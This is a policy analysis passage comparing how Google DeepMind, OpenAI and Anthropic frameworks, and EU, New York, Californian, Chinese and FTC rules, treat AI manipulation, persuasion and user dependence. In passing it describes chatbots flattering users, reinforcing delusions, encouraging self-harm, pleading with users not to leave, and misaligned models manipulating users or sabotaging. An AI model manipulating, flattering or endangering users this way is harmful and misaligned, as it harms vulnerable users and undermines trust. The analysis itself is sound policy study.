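The procedure also depends on people the company can reassign and rules it can rewrite. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August the company was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Outside organizations now examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can check whether OpenAI respects its own limits, but OpenAI has set none for persuasion.

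### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

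Staff run "early warning" tests before the first release of a new frontier model. They set an alert threshold below the one that requires safeguards, so that they have time to react. If a model reaches the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the higher one, and the company plans a response. A model that reaches the higher threshold needs safeguards, such as further training or account monitoring, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept the safety case before the company releases the model to the public.

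Some of the tests use human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design in which researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to a model that steers them, with or without being explicitly told to. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes and behavior again. The tests cover efficacy (how much the model changes people) and propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics).

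Even a clear experimental result leaves the company with a difficult judgment. Suppose 20% of 1,000 people in a comparison group make a harmful financial choice, and 26% of another 1,000 do so after talking to the model. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 10. The model evidently has some effect, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so the company must decide whether 6 points is enough.

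The threshold also leaves out most of the harms in the earlier sections. It applies to misuse, in which someone uses the model to cause harm, so it does not cover a chatbot that reinforces a delusion because post-training made it agreeable. For biological and chemical weapons, DeepMind also has a lower threshold that covers significant but not severe harm, but it has no such threshold for manipulation.

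Another rule lets the company consider other public models. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing the company's new model adds less risk. This makes sense for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, none has to be the first to make its model less manipulative.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new version an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Disclosure is also limited, since DeepMind says only that it "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

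### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did track persuasion. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o "medium" for it and "low" in every other category. It removed persuasion in April 2025, when it introduced five criteria for the risks it tracks:

- Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow the relevant capability.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
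- Net new: people could not do the same thing with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can repair it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet the criteria, without explaining which ones it fails. Persuasion probably meets the second, that the risk be measurable, since experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured it to within a few points on a scale. The third, that the harm be severe, and the fifth, that it be instantaneous or irremediable, are harder to meet. Opinions shift gradually and often shift back, although a country cannot easily rerun an election decided by a deception campaign.

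OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its written rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Fortune (2025) reports that some experts praised the clearer risk categories while others criticized the removal of persuasion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, accepts the removal in a footnote but raises concerns about the remaining thresholds, especially for cyberattacks.

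In May 2026, harmful manipulation reappeared as one of four systemic risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It states that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

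That argument is sound for influence operations, whose individual requests often look harmless, but it is weaker for one-to-one persuasion. Costello and colleagues found that some models refuse to promote conspiracy theories while others comply. A developer can test for this before release, without anyone being misled.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. It mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do to its users. The company addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

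Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework for regulators in December 2025. It does cover harmful manipulation, and it assigns capabilities to tiers. Anthropic publishes scores for sycophancy and political even-handedness with some new models. Outsiders can use these scores to compare models, but a bad score has no consequences under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
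|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in the main safety framework | Exploratory threshold | Removed in April 2025 | No threshold |
| Manipulation in a separate compliance framework | Not needed, since the main framework covers it | Listed, but without tiers | Covered, with tiers |
| Preferred approach | Tests before release, then safeguards and a safety case | Usage rules and monitoring after release | Usage policy and research, beside the compliance tiers |

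### Why a limit is harder to set than for weapons

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Whether a model does this can be hard to judge, but almost everyone agrees that such help is bad. The ability to influence people, however, can do good or harm. A chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit changes beliefs and behavior in a high-stakes matter, as does one that persuades a patient to stop taking necessary medicine. The same model can talk people into or out of conspiracy theories, and a cap on its persuasiveness would prevent both.

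People also disagree about which changes are harmful. A voter who switches parties after talking to a chatbot may have learned something or may have fallen for a one-sided argument, and the parties will disagree about which.

The harm is often spread thinly over many people. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk, which follows Californian law, includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If a model's bad advice cost each of a billion users $5 a year, the total would be $5 billion, but no single incident would come close to the limit. A user who slowly withdraws from friends doesn't produce an incident. By the time researchers have followed enough users for a year to measure such changes, the company may have replaced the model several times.

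### European law

The main American and European rules in force on December 6, 2026, are as follows.

| Law | In force since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative systems | February 2025 | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks |
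| New York's companion chatbot law | November 2025 | A plan for users who express suicidal thoughts; regular notices that the companion is not human |
| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | A published suicide-prevention plan; extra protection for minors |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | January 2026 | A published framework for catastrophic risks |

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of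 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Companion apps that plead with users not to leave show how hard these conditions are to meet. The plea is arguably a manipulative technique and does change what people do, but staying for a few more messages is not significant harm. A regulator would have a better case against an app that did this every night to someone who was losing sleep or their job.

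The ban applies to systems regardless of which model they run on. A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and the EU's Code of Practice explains how. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's requirements are binding. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it intended to sign. According to the Code's objectives, reproduced online by Zacherl, following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence of it.

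Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A signatory must collect evidence, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, keep monitoring after release, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories must also base development and release decisions on whether the risks are acceptable, and assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company. The institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) adds that the safeguards must cover the model's whole life.

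The Code also asks for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies may use other criteria for risks they identify themselves, but not for the four risks the Code names, which include manipulation. OpenAI's framework has no tier for manipulation, so it appears not to meet this requirement. OpenAI could reply that an arbitrary tier would be worse than none while the science is at such an early stage. DeepMind's threshold is a compromise, because it has the form of a tier but does not specify how to measure it.

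### Companion chatbots in New York, California and China

New York's law requires operators of AI companions to have a way of detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

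California requires a notice that a chatbot is AI only where a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, but it also requires operators to publish their suicide-prevention plans. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. From July 2027, they must also report each year on their crisis referrals. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on the state alone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, fearing that it could in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

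The crisis plans address a documented failure, since chatbots sometimes encouraged self-harm in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. The notices have much less evidence behind them. Many people attached to a chatbot already know that it is a machine, and a notice every three hours would not reach a user who talks to it for an hour every night.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The rules would bar providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and require them to watch for signs of dependence and step in. Providers would also have to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and give them an easy way to leave, which would rule out chatbots pleading with users to stay. A human would have to take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide.

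These provisions fit the evidence on dependence better than a notice does, but they require providers to analyze users' emotions and their most private conversations to judge whether they are becoming dependent. That is a serious danger in a country where state offices already use AI to investigate citizens, and the same draft barred content that endangers national security.

### The FTC and the White House accord

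The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a law specific to AI. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they profit from user engagement. These orders collect information and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had since subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents while investigating possible violations of consumer protection law.

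This power suits harms that have no set threshold. If the agency can show that a company advertised a protection that did not work, it does not have to establish how much dependence is too much. The power is less suited to political persuasion, where a company may not have promised any protection.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Auditors checking whether companies follow their own rules could examine Google's manipulation threshold, but OpenAI has no equivalent.

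### Whether rules have changed what companies do

Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics more often than other models do, which is the clearest evidence that regulation changes models' answers. China's censorship rules work partly because refusals are easy to define and count, unlike dependence or manipulation.

European and Californian rules have changed companies' documents, but it is uncertain whether the rules have changed any model. OpenAI and Anthropic both cover manipulation in the frameworks they wrote for regulators, although their voluntary frameworks have no threshold for it. OpenAI's framework for regulators mostly describes an approach the company had already chosen.

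The effect of the companion laws is hard to isolate. OpenAI added break reminders and new crisis measures in 2025, before either law took effect. New York had already passed its law, but the company was also facing bad publicity and lawsuits.

Lawsuits may have had more influence than statutes. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 under public pressure, while facing lawsuits over young people who were harmed or died, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The company promised additional protections, but no outside body had to approve the product before teenagers used it. Less than two months later, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested it, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for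 Teens an unacceptable risk*.

### Binding rules, voluntary standards and free speech

The main argument for binding rules is that a company may lose users to competitors if it alone makes its chatbot less flattering or less warm. Anthropic makes a similar argument about catastrophic risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances, so the company thinks that third parties should ideally judge the safety of all frontier developers. The argument seems at least as strong for dependence and sycophancy, because users reward these faults directly.

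Supporters of voluntary standards answer that nobody yet knows what to require. Both DeepMind and OpenAI call their work on manipulation exploratory. A law requiring a particular test could force companies to keep using it after researchers find a better one. Companies can revise their own rules quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. But that freedom also let OpenAI drop persuasion from its rules in a routine update.

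California's frontier law takes a middle course by requiring companies to publish a framework but largely letting them choose its contents. Anthropic supported the law partly for this reason. Mandatory publication lets people notice when a company weakens a commitment. The law would be more useful for the risks in this report if it also required test results for manipulation and dependence, which its definition of catastrophic risk mostly leaves out.

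Free speech is a stronger objection to limits on political persuasion than to rules about companion chatbots. American courts rarely let the government restrict speech because of its content, and persuading voters is central to what the First Amendment protects. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections on First Amendment grounds. The law is less settled on whether a chatbot's own output counts as protected speech. That same year, a judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI.

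Lawmakers also have a practical reason for restraint, because someone has to decide which influence is harmful, and a government may be tempted to include criticism of itself. Rules about design carry less of this risk. A legislature can require a crisis plan, or forbid a companion app to make users feel guilty for leaving, without judging any political opinion. Capping how far a chatbot may move people's views on immigration would require legislators to decide how much persuasion citizens may hear.
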